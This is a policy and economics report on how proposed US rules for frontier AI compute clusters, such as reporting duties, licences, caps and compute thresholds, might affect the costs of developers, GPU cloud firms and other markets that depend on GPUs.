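# Would tighter regulation of frontier AI compute clusters change the economics of GPU-dependent projects?

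## What is a frontier compute cluster, and what would tighter regulation of one involve?

A frontier compute cluster is a group of AI chips, usually tens of thousands or more, with networking fast enough for them to work together on one job and enough combined computing power to train AI models at or near the current best. A few large companies own or rent such clusters. Many more businesses, universities and public bodies use the same kinds of chip in smaller quantities, or pay to use models trained on frontier clusters. Since 2023, US officials and members of Congress have proposed several ways to oversee this hardware and the models it produces, from requiring owners to report that a cluster exists to limiting the pace of AI development. As of December 2026, no US law required a licence to own a large cluster, so most claims about what a licence would cost rest on proposals, financial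 models and comparisons with other kinds of rule.

### Chips, clusters and the work they do

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that performs thousands of simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, but the design also suits AI models because most of the time needed to run them goes to multiplying very large tables of numbers. In this report, "GPU" also covers other AI chips, such as Google's tensor processing units. "Compute" means the processing power these chips supply. Engineers measure the amount of computation in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations) and the speed of a chip or cluster in FLOP/s (operations per second).

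A cluster does two kinds of work. Training produces a model, by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model performs well on its training material. Inference is running the finished model for users. The size of a training run follows from four quantities:

training compute = number of GPUs × top speed of each GPU × share of that speed achieved × running time

Suppose that 100,000 GPUs, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, run for 90 days at 40% of that speed. The run performs about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and uses 216 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour, the usual unit of price), so every ten cents on the hourly price adds $21.6 million to the bill. These inputs are round numbers chosen for illustration, but they suggest why a small change in the price of compute matters at this scale and why a fixed legal fee might not.

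Developers concentrate their chips because training requires fast connections between GPUs. Each GPU handles its own share of the data or its own part of the model, and the GPUs must exchange results before any of them can start the next step. A large run repeats this cycle many times, and one slow connection delays all the other GPUs. Links within a building are much faster than links between cities, so a developer puts as many chips as it can on one site, or on a few sites connected by dedicated fibre. Power supply also favours concentration. At roughly one kilowatt per GPU, before cooling and networking, 100,000 GPUs draw about 100 megawatts, and a developer that has secured a grid connection of that size has a strong incentive to use all of it.

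Inference is easier than training to spread across many sites, because a single request usually occupies a handful of GPUs for a short time. A popular service may still need as many chips in total as a training run. The boundary between training and inference has become less clear. In much current training, the model attempts a task many times and learns from the scored attempts, and producing those attempts is itself inference. Anyone drafting a rule for "training clusters" would have to decide how to count that work.

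### Who owns the hardware and who pays for it

The chip maker supplies the cluster's GPUs. Nvidia, the largest, designs GPUs that other companies manufacture. The data centre owner supplies the building, the power connection and the cooling, and a cloud company installs the chips and rents them out. Some cloud companies are hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which pay for most of their construction from their own cash flow. Others are GPU cloud companies, whose main business is renting out GPUs that they usually bought with borrowed money. Model developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, use the cluster to train and run models. Other firms rent GPUs for their own projects, such as simulating molecules or rendering film, and some buy a model's output without renting GPUs.

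One company can have several of these roles. Google designs chips, owns data centres, runs a cloud business and develops models, so a new duty on any of the four would add to its own costs. A start-up that rents 50 GPUs has only the last role. It could still end up paying for a rule that legally binds only the cluster owner, depending on pass-through, the share of a new cost that reaches the buyer as a higher price.

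### Five measures, from lightest to heaviest

"Tighter regulation" could mean any of the following, alone or in combination.

| Measure | What it demands | How it could reach a project's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule | A cluster owner or developer tells the government about a cluster or training run, and needs no permission. | Staff and lawyers spend time on paperwork, which adds to the owner's overheads. |
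| Customer checks | A cloud company verifies who rents large amounts of compute, and sometimes why. | The renter supplies documents and may wait before its job can start. |
| Licence | A firm obtains permission before it builds a cluster, operates it or uses it for a given purpose. | Delay leaves expensive chips idle, and lenders may charge more when repayment hangs on an official decision. |
| Security or audit conditions attached to a licence | The licence holder meets set standards, such as physical protection of the site or access for outside auditors. | The owner buys extra equipment and services and tries to recover the money through its hourly prices. |
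| Cap | Nobody may exceed a fixed limit on cluster size, on training compute or on their growth. | Capacity becomes scarcer for those whom the limit binds, and they may have to pay more or do less. |

The table ranks the measures by how much control they give the government, which may not match their ranking by cost. A licence granted within a week could cost less than customer checks that delay thousands of renters. Costs also depend heavily on details such as whether work may continue while an application is pending, and whether permission covers a building once or each training run separately. A figure for "the cost of AI regulation" is of little use unless readers know which of the five measures it covers and who must comply.

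Local rules on land, water and electricity are separate from regulation of compute, though they often affect the same buildings. A county can refuse planning permission or pause new data centres, a water authority can limit cooling, and a utility can make a developer wait for a grid connection or pay for new lines. These decisions protect neighbours, water supplies and household bills. They usually depend on how much land, water or power a site uses, not on what its chips compute, so a warehouse of ordinary storage servers can face the same obstacles as a frontier cluster. They can easily cost a project more than a federal reporting duty would, since a data centre without power earns nothing. Local disputes are useful evidence of how delay affects an investment, but they don't help much in estimating the cost of complying with rules on compute use, because they involve no model audits or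 customer checks.

### US law as of December 2026

The federal government came closest to a reporting rule for clusters under President Biden. His Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told the Department of Commerce to collect reports on large training runs and large clusters. Anyone who acquired or possessed such a cluster was to report details including its location and total computing power. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, ran a pilot survey and in September 2024 proposed a rule requiring such reports every quarter. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the Bureau had issued a final rule, and the proposal never took effect. Commerce had also proposed in January 2024 that US cloud companies verify their foreign customers, but it had not finished that rule either when Trump revoked the order.

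Pressure for some kind of check remains. Export controls already restrict who abroad may buy the most advanced GPUs, but they give the government little information about who uses a chip after it is sold. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in the first week of December 2026, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China through a company named Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it.

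States have moved faster than Congress, but their laws put duties on the companies that develop frontier models rather than on compute clusters. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues note that a White House task force has also given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

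### The three bills in Congress

Three frontier AI bills were under consideration in early December 2026. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models, and would give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act would require developers of the most advanced models to publish information about them, submit to audits and report serious incidents, with heavier duties for larger developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a release from Obernolte's office, presents the bill as a way to replace a patchwork of state rules with one national standard. Trahan has since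 revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced it on December 3 in a news release that Targeted News Service carried. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. Both MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave the testing to independent verification organisations.

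The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, requiring models to meet safety standards before internal or external deployment, and making developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. The act is still a discussion draft, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. In an earlier announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs's office also promised civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. According to Hashim and colleagues, that power would begin almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months.

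None of this is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the July bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Any bill not passed before the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The two sponsors' releases on FRONTIER and SAFE include no estimate of compliance costs.

### Rules for models and rules for clusters

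The bills are mainly about models and the companies that develop them. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a close reading from the Canary Institute, covers the clearest example, FRONTIER as its sponsors first introduced it. That version would require a company that trains a model with more than a set amount of compute to publish transparency reports and notify the government of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also create a public register of the larger frontier developers, but not of their data centres. On this reading, a GPU cloud company that trains no frontier models of its own would have no obligations under the bill, however many GPUs it had.

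The emergency power in the July text has the same focus. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a fresh finding, and violations could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day. A 90-day order would last as long as the whole training run in the earlier example, but it would stop work on only one model. The cluster could train something else or serve customers in the meantime if its owner or tenant had other work ready.

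A licence to release a model and a licence to switch on new GPUs impose different costs. A developer that waits three months for permission to release a finished model loses three months of revenue from that model, but it can keep earning money from its GPUs. If a cluster owner waits three months for permission to switch on new GPUs, nobody can use them, while interest and depreciation continue. An estimate for licensing new GPUs therefore can't be applied to MONITOR, which proposes licensing model releases.

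A rule for models could still affect the owners of clusters through their customers. A GPU cloud company may depend on a single developer for much of its income. If regulation made that developer's revenue less certain, lenders might charge the cloud company a higher interest rate, even though it had no new legal duty. None of the three bills has been in force, so there is no direct evidence of how large this effect would be.

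SAFE comes closest to regulating the hardware directly. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within the Commerce Department, require companies to observe limits on capability growth or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one such input, so a regulator could perhaps use the clause to cap training compute.

The cost of reporting requirements is harder to estimate than it looks, even where the duty is clear. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the July version of FRONTIER specified very little of what an incident report must contain, left the rest to later regulation, and gave the new regulator no subpoena power and no money. A brief notice to an office without investigators might take a developer's lawyers an afternoon, while detailed technical annexes and follow-up demands could occupy a permanent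 team. The bill's text allowed for either, at least in what the report had to contain.

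## Which clusters would a compute threshold catch?

A rule aimed at large clusters needs a compute threshold, a number of FLOP or FLOP/s above which the legal duty begins. The main US drafts of 2023 and 2024 all set the threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations per second. At the end of 2024, only about one known site was that fast. By outside estimates, at least 21 were by the end of May 2026, and the largest now has nearly 15 times the threshold speed. Much of that growth comes from faster chips and bigger buildings, but the count also depends on how a rule measures an operation, which none of the drafts fully settled.

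### The definitions on paper

Under Executive Order 14110, in the Federal Register (2023), a cluster was reportable if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by networking of more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. These conditions were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce replaced them. The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in the Federal Register (2024) kept the speed threshold, raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the single-data-centre condition. It would also have applied to a company that planned to acquire such a cluster within six months.

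The networking condition separates clusters from ordinary cloud halls, where thousands of servers in one building do unrelated jobs. Training clusters commonly have links of 400 gigabits per second or more, so raising the minimum from 100 to 300 would probably have exempted some older halls but no frontier cluster.

The U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a December 2024 bill, returned to the 100-gigabit networking figure. It covered co-located machines of 10^20 operations per second, "including those connected" by fast networking, which a lawyer could read as making the network an example rather than a requirement. The bill has since lapsed.

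Thresholds on a training run are a different kind of test, because they count total operations and not speed. The executive order set one at 10^26 operations, and a much lower one, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25. A cluster running exactly at the 10^20 line, and achieving 40% of its top speed, would need this long to reach 10^26:

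10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The same cluster would reach the EU threshold in three days and the biological one in 42 minutes. A cluster a quarter of the size would take about 116 days to reach 10^26. Its owner would not have to report the cluster, but the developer would have to report the model. A cluster far above the cluster threshold might never be used to train a large model.

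The two tests can also trigger different duties. Under the 2024 bill, the owner of a large data centre would have had to report it, while the developer of a large model would have faced a possible government review before release. The executive order combined the tests for foreign customers of US cloud companies. Until Commerce set its own criteria, a training run counted only if it exceeded 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster above the cluster threshold.

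### From operations per second to chips

The arithmetic itself is simple:

chips needed = threshold ÷ top speed of one chip

Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip when President Biden signed the order, performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A cluster therefore needs about 100,000 H100s to reach the 10^20 threshold, the same number as in the earlier training example.

The number of chips needed to reach the threshold depends on precision, the number of binary digits a chip uses for each number. Using fewer digits makes arithmetic less exact but faster, and halving the precision often doubles the speed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large AI data centres, uses a figure of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100 at 8-bit precision. At that speed, about 50,500 chips would reach the threshold.

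None of the three definitions specifies a numerical precision. They refer to "integer or floating-point operations" and to a theoretical maximum, which suggests the fastest mode on the chip maker's data sheet. They also refer to training, which suggests whichever mode developers train in. Developers have trained models in both the fastest mode and a slower one, so an owner of 60,000 H100s could argue for counting operations in either.

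Clusters built with newer chips need fewer of them to reach a compute threshold. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), a log of changes to its estimates, equates 58,300 B300 chips at a Meta site with 147,000 H100s, or about 2.5 H100s per chip. The B300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. For the next generation, Rubin, the log's projection for a site in Cedar Rapids implies roughly nine H100s per chip.

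| Chip | Number needed for 10^20 at 16-bit | Number needed at 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 101,000 | about 50,500 |
| Blackwell | about 40,000 | about 20,000 |
| Rubin | not estimated | about 5,600 |

The Blackwell row assumes that the ratio of 2.5, which Epoch calculates at 8-bit, also holds at 16-bit. That assumption is less safe for Rubin, and the Rubin figure is also based on a projection. Even so, the same legal threshold could correspond to 101,000 chips or 5,600, depending on the generation and the precision. The count could fall further if a regulator accepted the 4-bit speeds of recent chips as training speeds.

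BIS's proposal did settle two other points. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, the industry convention. Counting the pair as one would double every figure in the table. The proposal also excluded sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Chipmakers often advertise speeds that include this shortcut, and using those speeds would halve the figures.

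A rule that counted chips would avoid these arguments but wouldn't measure computing power. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, in China, has about 213,000 H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch's data, puts the site at about 32,000 H100 equivalents. That is under a third of the threshold at 16-bit precision, even though the site has twice as many chips as an H100 cluster would need to cross it.

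### Where real sites fall

The threshold would clearly catch the Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI estimates that the site had about 250,000 H100 equivalents in December 2025, or roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 Blackwell chips. That was 2.5 times the threshold at 16-bit precision and five times the threshold at 8-bit. By November 2026 the site had grown to about 1,019,000 H100 equivalents.

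A 100-megawatt site is less clear-cut. In Epoch AI's log, Meta's Aiken site has 129 megawatts of computing equipment and about 147,000 H100 equivalents, and its Los Lunas site has 118 megawatts and about 134,000. At the same ratio, 100 megawatts of Blackwell chips gives about 114,000 H100 equivalents, 13% over the threshold at 16-bit. Each chip accounts for about 2.2 kilowatts here, more than the round figure of one kilowatt used earlier. Such a site would have been the largest on record in the summer of 2024, but today it is far below frontier-training scale. Epoch AI's latest summary puts the largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,475,000 equivalents, about 13 times as many.

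The choice between 16-bit and 8-bit precision matters most for GPU cloud companies with mid-sized sites. CoreWeave has 20,096 Blackwell chips in Norway, which Globaia lists as 50,773 H100 equivalents. The site is at half the threshold at 16-bit and a fraction of a percent above it at 8-bit. Nebius, with 22,500 chips in New Jersey, and Firmus, with 18,400 in Melbourne, would both fall well short at 16-bit. At 8-bit, Nebius would exceed the threshold and Firmus would be just under it. The BIS proposal would not have exempted CoreWeave's cluster just because it is in Norway, since the proposal covered foreign branches of US companies and set no condition on a cluster's location.

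Epoch's estimates for these sites work out at about $38 million of capital per megawatt. At that rate, a Blackwell cluster that just reaches 10^20 would cost about $3.4 billion at 16-bit precision or $1.7 billion at 8-bit. These costs are modelled rather than taken from company accounts, but they suggest that anyone above the threshold has already spent more than a billion dollars or found a lender willing to provide it.

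### Why the number of owners grows

Epoch's site table dates each phase of construction, so it can be used to count the sites above the threshold at different times. The counts below exclude Zhangbei, which was above the threshold in the table before Epoch cut its estimate for the site.

| Date | Sites above 10^20 at 16-bit | Named owners of those sites | Sites above 10^20 at 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
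| End of 2024 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| End of 2025 | 11 | 6 | 20 |
| End of May 2026 | 21 | 8 | 31 |

The single site in 2024 was Colossus 1, which was right at the threshold, so the threshold matched the frontier at the time fairly well. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* likewise gives 100,000 H100 equivalents for the leading sites in mid-2024. Since then, the record has grown about 3.3-fold a year on Epoch AI's trend line, doubling about every seven months. The rate is uncertain because there are so few record-holders, and Epoch's simulations of errors in its data gave growth of 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

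Better chips also make the threshold easier to reach for companies that are not trying to build the largest clusters. An H100 cluster needs roughly 150 megawatts to reach 10^20 FLOP/s at 16-bit, judging by a SpaceXAI cluster in Atlanta made up almost entirely of H100s. A Blackwell cluster needs about 90 megawatts. At the same cost per megawatt, the capital needed falls from about $5.8 billion to $3.4 billion. A company could therefore cross the threshold by replacing old chips in a building it already has, even if it has no plans to train a frontier model.

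The number of owners has grown more slowly than the number of sites because the same few companies keep building. Of the ten sites that the 8-bit reading adds in May 2026, nine belong to companies already above the threshold at 16-bit and one has no named owner. BIS had expected its thresholds for models and clusters to cover between zero and 15 companies at first, none of them small, and the eight named owners are still within that range. It thought the number would rise, though updates to the thresholds might limit the increase.

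But eight is almost certainly too low. Epoch estimated that this data covered 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44% by September. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), sites of less than 100 megawatts are harder to find, and a Blackwell cluster now reaches the threshold at about 90 megawatts. The missing sites therefore probably include many near the threshold, where smaller owners would be. For example, Nebius's New Jersey site appears in the September data but not in the table behind these counts.

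Other errors could push the count in either direction. For sites that have never held the record, Epoch expects its computing estimate to be within a factor of 1.5 of the truth 80% of the time, so a site listed at 114,000 equivalents could easily be below the threshold. A listed site may also contain several separate clusters, since Epoch groups buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart whether or not a network joins them. When work is spread over several sites, any size test requires the regulator to decide which machines count as one cluster.

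One remedy is to let the threshold rise over time. If it had doubled every seven months from September 2024, it would have reached about 1.3 × 10^21 in November 2026, and only Colossus 2 would have exceeded it at 16-bit precision. The 2024 bill included a milder measure for models, requiring the Secretary of Commerce to recommend any changes to the definition of a covered model at least every two years. The requirement did not cover the definition of a data centre.

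### Does compute measure risk?

All of this assumes that the amount of compute is worth regulating. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts that the EU's training threshold separates high-risk systems from lower-risk ones, or that it will remain useful while the compute used for frontier models doubles about every six months. Better algorithms further weaken the link between compute and risk, since they let a developer reach the same capability with less compute.

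The drafters seem to have shared some of these doubts. The executive order's threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than its general one, which would make little sense if operations alone measured danger. Under the 2024 bill, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations counted only if it was also broadly capable or designed for sensitive subjects such as biology or cyber operations. The bill's definition of a data centre had no such condition. The objection is stronger for clusters, because a cluster's top speed doesn't show what it is used for. The same GPUs could train a dangerous model, answer customer-service questions or simulate the weather.

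Supporters of compute thresholds can concede most of this and still prefer them to the alternatives. Ansari summarises their case as three properties of compute. It is detectable because large clusters need buildings and a lot of power, excludable because governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and quantifiable. A cluster owner can also tell from a purchase order whether it will cross the threshold, months before anyone trains a model, whereas tests for dangerous abilities need a model to test. Small users fall far below the threshold. The start-up in the earlier example, with 50 rented GPUs, would have about one two-thousandth of the required 10^20 operations per second even if they were all H100s.

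This defence works better for clusters than for training runs. Ansari points out that authorities in the EU, the US and the UK rely on developers' own figures for training compute and have no independent technical way to check them. Clusters are easier to find from outside, as Epoch has shown using satellite images and permits, although errors of 50% would matter a great deal near the threshold. Including a harmless cluster by mistake also matters far less under a reporting rule than under a licensing requirement, which could leave its chips idle.

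Whether to raise the threshold over time depends on its purpose. A government that wants information about the industry's leaders should raise it as the largest cluster grows, which would limit regulation to a handful of companies. But a cluster that could train a dangerous model in 2024 can still train one today, probably a more capable one, and a rising threshold would eventually exempt its owner. A government worried about that has a reason to keep the threshold at 10^20 and accept regulating more owners each year, including some with no interest in frontier AI.

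## Which markets depend on frontier-scale hardware?

Frontier model development and large-scale GPU rental already depend on clusters above 10^20 operations per second. Self-driving is close to that threshold, and robotics may cross it in 2027 or 2028. Far more businesses rent a small part of such a cluster or pay to use a model trained on one. Drug companies, weather forecasters and universities mostly own or rent much smaller hardware, often less than a twentieth of the threshold, so a cluster rule would affect them through prices, if at all.

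### Running a cluster, renting part of one or buying a model's output

A project that runs its own frontier cluster is the most exposed, because any delay stops its work. But the firm with the legal duty may not be the one training models. Epoch AI's site data list Amazon as the owner of the cluster at New Carlisle, Indiana, and Anthropic as its user. Under the 2023 executive order, Amazon would probably have had to file the required report, but a delay in switching on the chips would have held up Anthropic's work. A developer that uses a whole site therefore counts here as running a cluster, even if a cloud company owns the chips.

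A project that rents a few dozen GPUs has no cluster to report, so regulation would affect it through its contract, the provider's questions and the hourly price. *GPUaaS*, a guide to GPU rental contracts by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes providers that already require customers to make commitments about who will use the chips and for what purpose, because of sanctions and export controls. New customer checks would add to those requirements. The contracts also set out what happens if the law changes, including whether either side may end the contract. Lenders read these clauses closely, since a cancelled contract can take away the income that repays the loan. If a rule stopped a provider from operating, a customer renting 50 GPUs could probably find another provider within days, but one renting 100,000 could not.

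Buyers of a model's output never deal with the cluster at all. They pay a subscription, or a fee based on how much text the model reads and writes, and a cluster rule can change both the price and the quality of the models on offer. The price effect is usually small by the time it reaches them. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on Anthropic's share prospectus, the company spent 48 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Suppose that a rule raised the cost of compute by 5% and Anthropic passed on every cent:

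rise in the model's price = 0.48 × 5% = 2.4%

If a business spends a tenth of its budget on Anthropic's models, its total costs would rise by 0.24%. This calculation excludes the cost of waiting an extra six months for a better model, which could easily be higher.

Even for buyers of output, the firm that first absorbs the cost can vary. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models through their cloud services. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic books all the revenue from such sales, pays for the compute and gives the cloud company a share. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. If the same GPUs had become more expensive then, Anthropic would have absorbed the increase first on sales of its models, while OpenAI's cloud partner would have done so on sales of OpenAI's.

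### Frontier developers and GPU cloud companies

Frontier developers use the largest clusters by a wide margin. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment, followed by New Carlisle with 1,037, OpenAI's Abilene site with 824, Meta's Prometheus with 676 and Microsoft's Fairwater in Atlanta with 636. All five are seven to 15 times the threshold at 16-bit precision. Sites now under construction will be larger. Epoch AI expects another Fairwater site, in Wisconsin, to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. It considers its power figures accurate to within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time.

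Developers also spread their work over several sites. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 1.7 million H100 equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The article estimates that Anthropic had a million or more and that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had 600,000 to 700,000. It also estimates that these three companies and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI compute. That estimate is tentative, especially for Google and Meta, which don't publish how they divide their chips.

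Much of the remainder runs systems that few people would call frontier AI. Meta, the clearest example, owned about 2.3 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch cites third-party estimates that roughly half of Meta's compute in the middle of that year went to recommender systems, which choose the posts and adverts that users see. If that share was the same in December, recommendations used about a million H100 equivalents. Some of those chips are probably in clusters above the threshold, and a rule based only on speed and networking would apply to them in full. Online advertising could therefore be one of the largest markets under a cluster rule, though it rarely comes up in the debate about frontier models.

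GPU cloud companies sell access to their clusters. Nscale, a British firm founded in 2024, agreed to build a Texas site of up to 240 megawatts for Microsoft, with about 104,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Its planned opening was in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Cuts Fourth Nscale Deal With Texas AI Data Center* (2025). At the Blackwell ratio from the previous section, the site would have about 2.6 times the threshold speed at 16-bit precision. It was part of a larger order for about 200,000 GPUs in four countries, according to *Nscale secures deal for 200,000 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs with Microsoft* (2025). Nscale leases the Texas site from another company, so a drafter would have to decide whether the landlord, Nscale or Microsoft counts as the owner.

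GPU cloud companies often announce plans at an early stage. Nscale (2026) has also publicised up to 1.35 gigawatts of capacity for Microsoft in West Virginia, but that figure comes from a letter of intent, which usually leaves both sides free to withdraw.

### Robotics and self-driving cars

Robotics could become the next market to need a frontier cluster. In September 2026, Nscale and Figure, a humanoid robot maker, announced a partnership covering up to 100,000 Nvidia Rubin-generation GPUs. The initial commitment is for $3.5 billion of compute, with the intention of going beyond $6 billion, and the first chips are due at Barstow, Texas, in the second half of 2027 (Nscale, 2026). Figure would use them to train the models that control its robots.

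The 100,000 figure is a ceiling. Nscale and its lawyers, Latham & Watkins (2026), both say only that the deal "represents the potential" to deploy that many. The sums involved also suggest a smaller number. At Epoch's average of about $38 million per megawatt, and 2.2 kilowatts per chip as at current Blackwell sites, 100,000 GPUs would cost about $8.4 billion to install, well above $6 billion. On the same assumptions, $3.5 billion would install about 42,000. Rubin chips may draw more power, which would raise the cost per chip. Installing 100,000 could still be profitable if Nscale rented the chips to another customer after Figure's contract ended.

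Even 42,000 Rubin chips would be more than seven times the threshold at 8-bit precision if Nscale joined them into one cluster. Nscale would have the reporting duty, and Figure would depend on Nscale's compliance for most of its training capacity. Part of the demand may also reflect how the companies financed the deal. The Next Web's *Nscale is selling Figure $3.5bn of compute and buying a stake* reports that Nscale has taken a stake in Figure and that Nvidia has invested in both companies. The agreement shows that a robotics company wants a frontier cluster, but it is weaker evidence that revenue from robots could pay for one.

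Developing self-driving cars already involves clusters near the threshold. Tesla told shareholders in July 2025 that Cortex, its training cluster in Texas, had reached about 67,000 H100 equivalents. That is two-thirds of the threshold at 16-bit precision and a third above it at 8-bit, and the US drafts did not specify which precision would count. A cluster rule could slow the training of the next version of the software, but it would not affect cars already on the road, which drive with small onboard computers.

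### Businesses that buy models, and the open-weight alternative

Most companies that build products on frontier models own no large cluster and instead buy model output, usually on flexible terms. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that enterprise customers who pay by use brought in about $13.1 billion, or 80%, of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been trying to move them to multi-year contracts that offer lower prices in return for a guaranteed minimum spend. Such a contract would give a customer some protection from a price rise but less freedom to switch providers.

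This market has grown quickly. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), 11,900 business customers each bring the company more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. A few companies that started by building on other firms' models now use compute clusters more directly. Epoch AI lists Cursor, which makes a coding tool, as a user of Colossus 2 alongside SpaceXAI and Anthropic. A delay to that site would affect Cursor's own work as well as the models it buys.

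Buyers can also use open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers learned in training so that anyone with enough GPUs can run a copy. Developers can train these models on much smaller clusters than the frontier companies use. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its December 2024 model, V3, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. That cluster is about 2% of the threshold at 16-bit. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei is also below the threshold, as the previous section found.

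A US rule on clusters would have little direct effect on these Chinese developers, which already face US export controls on chips. It might help them if it made American models more expensive or delayed their release. But the Chinese models are some months behind the best, and running one still takes GPUs. A company that switched to an open-weight model to avoid higher model fees would have to rent or buy chips, and the hourly price of those might have risen too.

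### Science, finance and graphics

Eli Lilly's drug-discovery cluster, LillyPod, which opened in 2026, is large for its industry but small compared with frontier clusters. It has 1,016 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, and NVIDIA calls it the most powerful system of its kind that a pharmaceutical company wholly owns and operates. Without the sparsity shortcut, it comes to about 5% of the threshold at 8-bit precision and 2.5% at 16-bit. NVIDIA's figure of more than 9,000 petaflops (9 × 10^18 operations per second) would put it at about 9%, but that figure probably includes sparsity or uses a lower precision, because it works out at nearly nine petaflops per chip, against about five at 8-bit on Epoch's Blackwell ratio.

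AI weather forecasting needs less than frontier-scale hardware. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, which forecasts the weather ten days ahead, on 32 of Google's own chips in about four weeks, and a single chip can produce a forecast in under a minute. National forecasting centres also run conventional simulations on supercomputers, mostly with high-precision arithmetic that AI training doesn't need.

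Some public supercomputers come close to the threshold. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has about 44,000 AMD accelerators, each roughly as fast as an H100. It reaches about 44% of the threshold at 16-bit precision and falls just below it at 8-bit. The US Department of Energy has also announced Solstice, a planned system of 100,000 Blackwell GPUs at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, which would be well above the threshold. Whether a cluster rule applied to federal laboratories would depend on its wording.

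University clusters are far smaller. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) found that even the most powerful university-owned systems usually peak between 0.1 and 10 petaflops, which it describes as orders of magnitude below the other sectors it covers. These figures may understate the systems' speed on AI work, because scientific computing centres usually quote the slower 64-bit speeds. Newer university systems also exceed that range. Texas A&M University System's *Hardware Specifications* list 760 H200s and a 64-bit peak of 33.4 petaflops. At the precisions used for AI, that cluster would still have less than 2% of the threshold speed.

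Quantitative trading firms disclose little about their hardware. One exception is High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek, which built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. The cluster has roughly 3% of the threshold speed at 16-bit. Film studios can use thousands of GPUs, but each machine can draw a separate frame without waiting for the others. Studios therefore have little need for the fast networking that the US drafts used to define a cluster, and even a very large rendering centre might not qualify. A studio that generates video with an AI model, by contrast, is buying the output of somebody else's training.

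The table below compares these markets. Most of the clusters listed are individual examples, and secretive industries such as finance may have larger ones.

| Market | Example of a cluster | Dependence on frontier hardware | Above 10^20 operations per second? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model developers | Colossus 2, 1,246 MW | Run it, sometimes as sole tenant | Yes, nearly 15 times |
| GPU cloud companies | Nscale in Texas, about 104,000 GPUs planned | Run it for others | Yes, about 2.6 times at 16-bit |
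| Online advertising | Meta, perhaps a million H100 equivalents over many sites | Run it | Probably at some sites |
| Model subscriptions and agents | Usually none | Buy output | No |
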